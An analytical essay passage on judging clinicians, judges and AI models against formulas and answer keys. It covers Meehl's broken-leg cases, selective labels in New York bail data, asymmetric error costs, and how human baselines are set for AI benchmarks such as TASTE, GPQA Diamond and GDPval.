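In Meehl's most famous example, a sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is immobilized in a hip cast, a fact that nobody put in the record. It would be absurd to keep predicting that he will go to the cinema.

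Someone who knows about the leg can tell apart cases that are identical in the formula's data. Take the 100 identical cases again, of which 70 are positive. A person who recognizes 10 of the 30 negative cases and predicts "positive" for the rest will get 80 right, 10 more than the best possible rule based on the original record. The scoring still uses averages, so the formula's guaranteed advantage depends much more on keeping the data fixed than on averaging.

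Such knowledge helps only if it is reliable. Grove and Meehl point out that two things are almost certain in the broken leg case, since anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A dean who expects a student's family troubles to ruin her grades could be wrong both about how troubled she is and about how trouble affects grades. If the dean has an independent 70 percent chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about both is only 49 percent.

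Facts that are each rare can together affect many patients. Suppose there are 50 different facts that should overturn a formula's prediction, and each applies, independently, to one patient in 500. Nearly one patient in ten will have at least one of them. But in a sample of 3,000 patients, each fact will appear only about six times, which is too few to estimate its effect well. This is a good reason to keep a person involved even when the formula is better on average.

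Grove and Meehl use the contests to argue that clinicians' exceptions usually fail. When a clinician and a formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together. So if the clinician loses overall, the formula must have been right in most cases where they disagreed. The arithmetic is correct, but a clinician can disagree with a formula without having noticed anything special. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements may come from clinicians weighting ordinary facts poorly or inconsistently, and that these could hide a smaller number of good exceptions.

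Suppose that a clinician disagrees with a formula in 200 cases. In 40 of them she has noticed a real broken leg, and she is right in 36. In the other 160 she is merely inconsistent, and she is right in 56. She gains 32 correct answers on the first group and loses 48 on the second, so she finishes 16 behind the formula. If she had followed the formula except when she saw a broken leg, she would have finished 32 ahead of it. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling a formula, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this distinction works in practice.

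The value of private knowledge can be very uncertain. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, discuss doctors who can see facts about a patient that treatment guidelines ignore. Letting the doctors choose is better if everyone involved reasons perfectly, but it may not be if the doctors make mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski cite a result about two treatments that each either work or fail. Suppose treatment A would work for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 50 percent. If nobody knows how well doctors match patients to treatments, leaving the choice to them could succeed for anywhere between 10 and 100 percent of patients, while giving everyone treatment A would succeed for 60 percent.

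Meehl proposed addressing this uncertainty by counting how often a clinician has been right after saying that a case is different. Recht's derivation then applies to a record that includes these hunches. Dawes and colleagues would put even a clinician's overall impression into the formula, so that researchers could measure its value instead of assuming it.

Counting is the right test, but it can take years. A clinician who overrules the formula once a month will have about 50 cases after four years. If she was right in 30 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for her success rate would run from about 46 to 74 percent, so she might be doing no better than chance. Even if the count favours her, she or someone like her will have to keep noticing broken legs for the improved formula to use.

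### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Counting right answers treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A rule misses 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while a clinician misses 10 and raises 90. The table measures harm in units of one false alarm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Harm if a miss is 3.5 times as bad | Harm if a miss is 10 times as bad |
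|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 30 | 20 | 50 | 125 | 320 |
| Clinician | 10 | 90 | 100 | 125 | 190 |

The rule is 95 percent accurate and the clinician 90 percent. Telling all 1,000 patients that they are healthy would also be 90 percent accurate. If a miss does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule does 30*c* + 20 units of harm and the clinician 10*c* + 90. The two are equal when *c* is 3.5. Above that, the clinician does less harm despite making twice as many errors. For a disease that is deadly when untreated and easy to rule out with a second test, *c* could be far higher.

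The break-even point also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were ill and error rates stayed the same, the rule would miss 3 and raise 22 false alarms, while the clinician would miss 1 and raise 99. The clinician would then do less harm only if a miss were more than 38.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result from a clinic where the disease is more common applies to its own patients.

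None of this contradicts Recht's derivation, because his scoring function can give any weight to each kind of error. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, a rule minimizes harm by classifying a patient as ill when the chance of illness is above 1/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad, 22 percent when a miss is 3.5 times as bad, and 9 percent when it is 10 times as bad. If the rule in the table used the 50 percent threshold, lowering it might make the rule less harmful than the clinician, but its designers would have to test that.

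The people affected may also disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A missed cancer may matter more to a patient than the price of another scan matters to the hospital. Recht adds that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that the official score leaves out. A clinician who seems inaccurate by that score may have been pursuing a different and perhaps better goal.

### Where averages are less informative

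The derivation doesn't apply to open-ended work, which has no short list of answers. If researchers supply a list of five diseases, a doctor who would have thought of a sixth gets no credit for it, and the doctor's score doesn't measure how often that would have happened.

Rare catastrophes fit the derivation in principle, since the scoring function can give them an enormous penalty, but a test may not contain any. If a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of containing none, so a rule's inability to predict one usually won't lower its score. Yet if each catastrophe does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, missing them all does as much harm in the long run as a 10-point fall in accuracy. A table of past frequencies doesn't help with an event that has never happened, because it puts the chance at zero.

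A good theory can help in such a case. If lorries twice as heavy are about to start using a bridge, an engineer can calculate whether it will hold, even though no bridge in the local records has ever collapsed. Grove and Meehl set three conditions for predicting from a theory. The theory must be fairly complete and well supported, the forecaster must have access to the facts the theory requires, and instruments must measure those facts accurately. The engineer can often meet all three, but Grove and Meehl think no social science meets any of them.

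A therapist who predicts a patient's behaviour from a theory of the patient's mind faces a serious problem, because the therapist has to guess at future events, such as a lost job or a new friendship, that may change the outcome. A formula based on past cases doesn't need to identify these events, because the frequencies in those cases already include their combined effect. An engineer's prediction about a structure deserves more trust than the therapist's, even if neither has a long personal record, because other engineers have tested the same mechanics on many other structures.

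### Does the argument undermine the findings?

Recht describes Meehl's contest as a rigged game, but researchers often gave the people extra information, which broke the rule that favoured the formula. Recht's derivation therefore did not rule out a human victory in those studies. The people could have won by noticing "broken legs", decisive facts about a case that the formula left out, but they seldom did. Their failure is evidence about human judgment that Recht cannot derive from the rules.

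Fixed data could still handicap clinicians in another way. According to *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook page, clinicians may not know how they make decisions, so the facts they tell researchers to record may not be the ones they use. That objection is reasonable to a degree for comparisons based on the facts clinicians chose, but much weaker for those in which the clinicians met the people they were judging.

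Recht's argument is most useful for describing where the findings apply. Meehl himself noted in 1954 that nearly all the studies had predicted success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he called for research into which situations suited each method. Parole boards and admissions offices make thousands of similar decisions from files, so the contests are a good guide to that part of their work. But researchers can run such contests only on tasks with outcomes they can list and score.

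The range of suitable tasks has grown since Meehl's day. In 1986 he remarked that computers could barely recognize printed characters. Language models can now process detailed health records, so more of what a clinician knows can go into the record, but better data do not settle what the score should measure. Bultheel (2026), reviewing Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, summarizes Recht's view that people cannot optimize a decision when they can't agree on a single goal or put a number on it. A psychiatrist deciding whether to commit a depressed patient to hospital has to weigh the risk of suicide against weeks of lost liberty. A formula may well estimate the risk better than the psychiatrist, but the estimate alone cannot show how much risk would justify locking someone up.

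## How can people be scored when the right answer is unknown?

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble if released before trial. The court can find out only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because outcomes, or labels, are recorded only for cases that were decided a certain way. Burgess's parole study had the same limitation, since he could check his points only against men who had been released.

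Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them fail, meaning that they miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judge's failure rate is 20 percent. An algorithm would also release 700 people, including 100 whom the judge detained. Of the other 600, whom the judge also released, 90 failed. The algorithm's failure rate would be 12.9 percent (90 in 700) if none of the 100 detained defendants would have failed, and 27.1 percent (190 in 700) if all of them would have. The judge's 20 percent lies within that range, so the data do not show whether the judge or the algorithm has the lower failure rate.

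The algorithm would have detained 100 people whom the judge released, and 50 of those failed. It therefore beats the judge if fewer than 50 of the 100 people it would release in their place would have failed.

People who claim that formulas beat criminal justice officials often don't account for missing outcomes. Gottfredson and Moriarty write in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions* that formulas outperform people in virtually every situation researchers have studied. They cite parole boards as an example but don't discuss the prisoners whose outcomes are missing.

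### Filling in the missing outcomes

The figures 12.9 and 27.1 percent are bounds. Bounds are trustworthy because they require no assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, but they are often too far apart to be useful. The gap depends on how often the algorithm would release someone the judge detained. With 20 such people instead of 100, it would be only 2.9 percentage points.

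Researchers can estimate a single failure rate by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If 25 percent of those similar defendants failed, an estimated 25 of the 100 detained defendants would have failed too, giving the algorithm a failure rate of 16.4 percent. The algorithm would then clearly beat the judge, but this assumes that the judge saw nothing important that was missing from the record. Gottfredson and Moriarty mention a person's demeanour in an interview as something a formula can't easily use. Researchers can at least report how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the result. Here, detained defendants would have to fail twice as often as similar released defendants before the algorithm stopped outperforming the judge.

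Professionals sometimes see things that the record leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, examined 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. At most levels of the score, doctors' decisions about whom to admit predicted which patients with the same score would suffer a serious complication. The doctors could evidently tell apart some patients to whom the formula gave the same score. A judge at a short hearing may learn much less than a doctor who examines a patient, but this needs to be tested.

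Scoring is also difficult when judges agree with each other. Standard corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones, so they need every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give extra weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) therefore proposes that algorithms learn from the experts' decisions where the experts are very confident, and from outcomes elsewhere. This may well produce a better algorithm, but it can't show whether the algorithm outperforms judges, because judges are right by definition wherever their decisions replace outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that all methods for filling in missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can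 verify.

### Lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release some people strict judges would have detained, and the court learns how those people behave.

Suppose the strict judge in the example has a lenient colleague who releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 180 of those released fail. Because all 800 were released, a researcher knows each one's outcome and doesn't have to guess. The researcher has the algorithm pick the 100 of them with the highest predicted risk. If 60 of the 100 failed, detaining them would have left 700 people released and 120 failures, a rate of 17.1 percent. The strict judge also released 700 people, and 20 percent of them failed.

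Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate is important. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm may just want to release more or fewer people, and someone who detains more people can have a lower failure rate without predicting any better.

This method has assumptions too. Cases must be assigned to judges almost at random, which won't happen if one judge always works on Saturday nights and sees different cases. The method also tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because the 200 people the lenient judge detained stay detained. If that judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the algorithm will get some of the credit. The comparison provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains.

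### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind. It used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, training a model on some of the cases and testing it on others. The model mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), the city's judges base their decisions on their own prediction of this outcome.

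Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the model choose whom to release. At the judges' release rate, crime (which here mostly means failure to appear) would fall by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. For the judge in the invented example, gains of that size would mean about 105 failures instead of 140, or about 174 people detained instead of 300.

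The simulation had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers also used the near-random assignment of cases to compare lenient and strict judges. Some of their evidence relies only on recorded outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This is good evidence that judges misjudged some high-risk defendants, but not that the model would have done better with the people judges detained.

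*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that in the same study, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions, without using the outcomes, would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Models of clinicians have also beaten the clinicians they copied, probably because the models are more consistent.

According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That figure is a share of judges, not of decisions, and the other judges may also predict poorly.

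### Experiments

Randomly choosing which cases come with the algorithm's advice can remove much of the guesswork. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go home on a signed promise to return. In randomly selected cases, the judges first received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment.

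To see why randomizing helps, count two kinds of error: releasing someone who fails, and detaining someone who would have behaved well. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But if *N* of every 1,000 defendants would behave well when released, the number wrongly detained is *N* minus the number who were released and did behave well. Suppose that judges without the score release 560 people who behave well and 140 who fail, while judges with the score release 590 who behave well and 130 who fail. Then

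errors without the score = 140 + (*N* − 560) = *N* − 420

errors with the score = 130 + (*N* − 590) = *N* − 460

Because the score was assigned at random, *N* is about the same in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. The score prevents 40 errors per 1,000 defendants, whatever *N* is. This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and if judges don't carry over what they learn from the score to cases without it.

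In the trial, judges often disagreed with the score, and when they did, its recommendation tended to be harsher than theirs. *Man and machine* reports that following the score alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, especially false alarms. The New York study tested a different algorithm in a different way, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Public Safety Assessment did worse than the judges partly because following it would have meant imposing cash bail more often. A court that read only the New York study and then adopted this score could have ended up jailing people for no benefit.

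A court could also run an experiment by releasing some of the disputed defendants at random. If it released 30 of the 100 people in the invented example and 9 of them failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole group's failure rate would run from about 14 to 46 percent. That whole range is below the break-even point of 50 percent, so the algorithm would probably be the better choice. But judges will be reluctant to randomly release defendants they think are dangerous, and the victims of any crimes that follow will not have agreed to take part in the experiment.

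### Aims that nobody recorded

Even when every outcome is recorded, the comparison may score people on something they weren't trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that a judge may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, while the model predicts missed court dates.

Suppose that of the 100 people the judge released and the algorithm would have detained, 50 missed a court date and none committed a violent crime. Of the 100 people the algorithm would have released instead, 20 would have missed a court date and 6 others would have committed a violent crime. If only court dates are scored, the algorithm does better, with 30 fewer missed dates. But if a violent crime is more than five times as bad as a missed date, the judge made the better choice.

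Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that their model could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. That is a good answer for the aims they could measure, but it doesn't cover things the data leave out, such as what happens to a small child when a parent goes to jail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) treats this gap as a reason to keep judges involved, since people would particularly want them to use morally relevant information that is missing from the training data. The same paper describes a study in which a simple decision tree with only a few cues accurately predicted British bail decisions. If judges seldom use the subtle information that supposedly makes them valuable, they deserve little credit for having it.

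Some unrecorded aims are less admirable, such as avoiding blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report it, but they are unlikely to report that a harmless person stayed in jail. Albright (2024) studied a period when bail judges got algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the results are consistent with judges using the recommendations to deflect blame if a decision goes badly. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors came from fear of blame rather than poor prediction, and a baseline measured before the algorithm was introduced would not describe how the same judges behave afterwards.

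The recorded outcome can also be a poor substitute for the one that matters. Courts, for example, use arrests because they have no direct count of crimes. Suppose that 20 percent of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, so the recorded rates are 10 and 5 percent. A formula that includes the defendant's address will predict arrests better than a judge who ignores it, even though the judge is right that the two groups are equally risky. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that giving a formula more data can't do harm, and adding the address here is an example of how it can.

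### When experts write the answer key

In many tasks the best available answer is an expert's opinion, so disagreement among experts limits how high anyone can score. Suppose 80 percent of experts would choose the same option in each two-way choice, and the answer key records the choice of one expert picked at random. The best possible strategy is to choose the popular option every time, which matches the key 80 percent of the time. A second expert picked at random would match it only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the time. A machine that had learned only what most experts prefer would therefore beat the typical expert by 12 percentage points.

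People gain an unfair advantage when researchers score them against a panel that includes them. If three people each toss a coin and the majority becomes the answer key, each of them will match the key 75 percent of the time, because at least one of the other two usually agrees. A machine that tosses a coin will match it 50 percent of the time. With five people, each member will still match the key 69 percent of the time. Researchers can remove this advantage by leaving each person out of the panel used to score that person, and by scoring the machine against the same reduced panels.

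The question that the experts answer also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against using labels from people who were asked only about facts to train a machine to make judgments. Recording whether a photograph shows a certain feature is a different task from deciding whether it breaks a rule, and the two kinds of label can lead to different verdicts on the same photograph.

### TASTE

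In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They gave each model pairs of proposals and asked it to predict which one in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would be right 77 percent of the time.

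Baig and colleagues built their answer key by having ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, score 135 AI-written proposals. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart, and they used that researcher's preference as the right answer. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test partly measures how well a model can predict one person's taste.

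No group of people took the same test as the models, so Baig and colleagues estimated a human score. For each pair of proposals, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the answer key. This avoids the worst of the panel problem. But the two scores in a pair often came from different people, one of whom may have been a harsher marker. Baig and colleagues think this makes their estimate slightly too low. Other reasonable calculations give different figures.

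| Calculation | Human agreement with the key |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: 85 pairs, leaving out 7 ties | 77% |
| The same, with half a point for each tie | About 75% |
| Other choices of which pairs to keep when a proposal appeared too often | 70–82% |
| Only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |
| All confidence levels, before discussion, for proposals on the same question | 53% |

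The task in the last row is much harder because it includes pairs that the researchers themselves found difficult to separate. Discussion and strong confidence together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The 77 percent is therefore a baseline for clear cases. On ordinary pairs, researchers who hadn't talked to each other agreed about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues also used agreement between researchers to justify their filters, so the final figure may be a little higher than it would be with a new group.

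Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the 85 pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 68 to 86 percent for the human score and about 50 to 70 percent for Fable 5. But the pairs overlap because they contain only 50 different proposals, so the true intervals are probably wider. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would still have been about 60 percent on average.

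There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it used more reasoning. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18. On those 18, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the human researchers had been told to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on those pairs rose by 17 points. The wording of the task also mattered. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 51 percent when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62 percent when asked to pick the better proposal.

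Even the 77 percent agreement isn't enough to work out how high a perfect judge would score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, the key is right with probability *r*, the second opinion is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. The two will agree with probability *rh* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*). If both are right 87 percent of the time, they will agree 77 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would score 87 percent. But they would also agree 77 percent of the time if one were perfect and the other were right 77 percent of the time. A perfect judge could therefore score anywhere from 77 percent, if the second opinion is the perfect one, to 100 percent, if the key is.

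It is also doubtful that every pair has a truly better proposal. In recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second look can fix. Another 21 percent came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In those cases both researchers may have read carefully, and a model that matches either judgment is not making an error in the ordinary sense.

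In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. One of the paper's authors conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is too short for a considered opinion. Both objections are reasonable. The result supports the modest claim that, in mid-2026, models were worse than researchers at predicting what a confident colleague would think of a proposal in a clear case.

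*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published about five weeks later, scores models by the results of experiments, without using expert opinion. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a research problem and a fixed budget, and a separate AI agent runs the experiments the model designs. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best human attempts. This doesn't conflict with the TASTE result, because TASTE tests judgment about which problems and plans are worth pursuing, while *TasteVal* supplies the problem.

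Researchers could also test that choice against results by carrying out both proposals in a sample of pairs and seeing which produced more. They would have to include some proposals that the experts had rejected. Otherwise they would learn only how the favoured ones turned out, just as a court sees how release turned out only for the defendants it released.

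## Which people should AI models be tested against?

Even with a reliable answer key, researchers have to decide whose scores to compare with the machine's. Margondai and colleagues report that on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from 2025, at least one person solved essentially every puzzle, but only 62 percent of 13,405 human attempts succeeded. A machine that solved 80 percent would beat the human success rate per attempt but solve fewer puzzles than people did collectively. The choice hardly matters at the very top of a scale, as with the 99.9 percent on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, that the launch page for OpenAI's recent model *GPT-6 Astra* reports. But many claims of "human level" concern scores nearer the middle, where the machine would beat one group of people and lose to another.

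| People tested | Question their scores can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience sample, such as colleagues or students | Can a person do this task at all? | Nobody knows whom they represent |
| Paid crowdworkers | How well would people hired online do this task? | Scores depend heavily on pay and effort |
| Graduates in the subject | Does the machine know what a trained person knows? | Training is not the same as experience |
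| Working experts | Is the machine's work as good as a professional's? | They are scarce and expensive, so samples are small |
| Representative public | What share of adults does the machine outperform? | Most adults can only guess at specialist questions |

A convenience sample is good enough for some purposes. If one colleague solves a puzzle, that proves a person can do it. But testing ten colleagues doesn't show what share of people can, so reporting their average as "human performance" is misleading. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines in AI testing that found small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

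### Who counts as an expert?

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual figures of 65 percent for experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, and 34 percent for skilled people from outside it, even though the latter spent more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Guessing would earn 25 percent. When the test appeared in late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 percent, slightly above the skilled non-experts but far below the experts.

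Many reports add that the experts' score rises to 74 percent after an allowance for mistakes. One of the test's makers explains this figure in a post on NYU's website. When experts tried to answer each other's questions, they disagreed with the question's writer 35 percent of the time. In a quarter of those cases, they described how they had gone wrong. Adding those cases, about 9 points, to the 65 percent where they agreed gives 74 percent, the post's estimate of the share of questions with one objectively correct answer. The other 26 percent could be faulty questions or mistakes that the experts never recognized.

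Giving the experts credit for answers they got wrong is a reasonable way to judge the questions, but the resulting 74 percent is an idealized score and a poor human baseline. Their observed score was 65 percent, which is somewhat unfair to them because some of the questions they "missed" had no right answer.

The original participants can't supply a baseline for GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which researchers usually test models, because their answers were used to select the questions. The makers kept a question only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The experts' score on Diamond therefore could not fall below 50 percent. At least two of the three non-experts who tried each question also had to get it wrong, so the non-experts' score could not exceed 33 percent. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of model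 results, describes Diamond as questions on which experts achieve 65 percent, but that figure comes from the full, unfiltered collection. Romero and colleagues put the experts' score on Diamond at about 70 percent. A sound figure has to come from experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

For a while, these differences determined whether a model was judged to outperform experts. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports a standard error of about 2 to 3 points for a model's score. With an error of 2.5 points, a model scoring 70 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 75 percent, which includes every expert figure in use.

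Models have since outscored all of them. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its overall index in September because the best models had saturated it, scoring too near the top to be told apart. Vals AI, another evaluator, lists a top score of 95.45 percent on its page *GPQA Diamond* and says it no longer runs the test on new models.

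Scores this high are also evidence about the questions. If a share *f* of them were faulty, and a model answered every sound question correctly but could only guess at the rest, it would score 1 − 0.75*f*. A score of 96.3 percent would then mean that at most about 5 percent were faulty. Alternatively, the model may sometimes reproduce mistakes in the answer key, either because it has seen the answers or because it can predict how question writers go wrong. The NYU post discusses a quantum computing question with a wrong formula, for which a physicist could still work out the intended answer. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found the large majority of Diamond questions valid, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain much of the models' lead over experts.

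Even a new panel of scientists would only show how well scientists answer exam questions. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, comes closer to comparing models with people at work. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and each require a finished piece of work. Professionals also graded the work, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model of 2025 matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the tasks.

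By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had set human performance on its version of GDPval at 1,000 points on an Elo scale, which rates performance from paired comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 818 points would mean winning about 99 comparisons in 100. However, the judges in this version are AI models, and some of the lead could reflect their preferences. Having professionals grade a sample of the same pairs would show how much.

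### A representative public

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, want a baseline for general intelligence instead of a particular job. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would give people and machines the same tasks, instructions and tools. They propose sampling representative adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a compromise, because they want to capture the full range of human ability, which calls for sampling widely, but also to learn how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through formal education.

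The education requirement makes the human baseline harder to beat. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's adults meet it, and that a system outperforms half of them and 80 percent of the rest. The system would be at the 50th percentile of Burnell and colleagues' sample but the 59th percentile of all adults. Both figures are correct, but only the second supports a headline that says "better than most people".

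According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They describe a system just above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If a person's ten scores were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be higher, but it would still be well below half. The median on all ten faculties is a composite of many people, so a system that reached it would be more versatile than the typical person.

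Measuring the top of the human range requires a large sample. A random group of 100 adults has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the top 1 percent, so a claim about the 99th percentile based on 100 people is mostly guesswork. No sample of the public, however large, can replace specialists. Most adults would score close to the guessing rate on GPQA, so a system could outperform nearly all of them and still know too little chemistry to be useful to a chemist.

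### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues, whose reference population is everyone alive, rate each test question by the share of people who could answer it. If that share is *p*, the question's level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where the base *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each step. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in 1,000 is level 3. One of their examples asks for a man's walking speed, given a formula and the length of his pace. In PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, 19 percent answered it correctly. If 19 percent of humanity could do the same, the question would be at level 0.72. If only 8 percent could (an invented figure), it would be at level 1.10.

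Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the 8 percent is an estimate. Romero and colleagues start from five sets of real results. Two are international school surveys. The third is a reasoning test called ICAR, whose main sample was nearly 97,000 people, mostly students and about three-quarters of them in the United States. The fourth is a two-minute test taken by 168,415 middle-aged and older Britons, and the fifth is a set of questions answered by 189 residents of the United States and Britain. The researchers gave five language models each question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. They asked the models to estimate what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language.

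Romero and colleagues checked this method on a smaller extrapolation with a known answer. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or older participants, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. This worked well on ICAR, where the models' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup.

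On TIMSS, a school survey of mathematics and science, the models were little help. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Three of the five models also had larger average errors than the unadjusted rates. The results were better for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia (a correlation of 0.59) than for one that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia (0.02). Romero and colleagues interpret this as a measure of cultural distance from the models' training data. They may be right, but a world scale depends much more on accurate estimates for countries like Indonesia than for Australia.

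Extrapolating from a test sample to the whole world is a larger step still, and no true rate exists to check the result against. On ICAR, two models' world estimates must have differed from each other by at least about 17 points on average, because one model's estimates differed from the recorded rates by an average of 17 points and the other's by 34.

Using these estimates, Romero and colleagues calculated a separate base for each ability. Going up one level divided the number of people who could succeed by about 5 for knowledge, by 32 for the length of the task, and by only 1.6 for comprehension. If those figures are right, far fewer people can succeed at level 4 in some abilities than in others, so anyone comparing a machine's levels across abilities needs to correct for this. But for social cognition, harder questions came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them.

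A language model is therefore helping to set the human standard by which people will judge language models. Romero and colleagues deny that the scale is circular, and compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then using it to measure feet. That is a good defence of the unit, but researchers still have to measure people's abilities. Romero and colleagues also acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes its average easier for a machine to reach than that of healthy, educated adults. The scale could be useful for describing how rare an ability is, but at present its upper levels are estimates by AI models, and a report that uses them should label them as such.

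### The average person, the best person and the group

Researchers can compare an AI model with the average member of their chosen population, the best member, or several members together. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) makes all three comparisons for reading emotions. It uses two tests that show photographs of people's eyes and offer four words for what each person might be feeling. The human scores came from an earlier study, in which 17,680 people took the original test and 9,295 took a newer, multiracial version. The researchers gave each test 100 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

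| | Original test (36 photographs) | Multiracial test (37 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, average run | 90% | 83% |
| Best person | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, best run | 97% | 92% |
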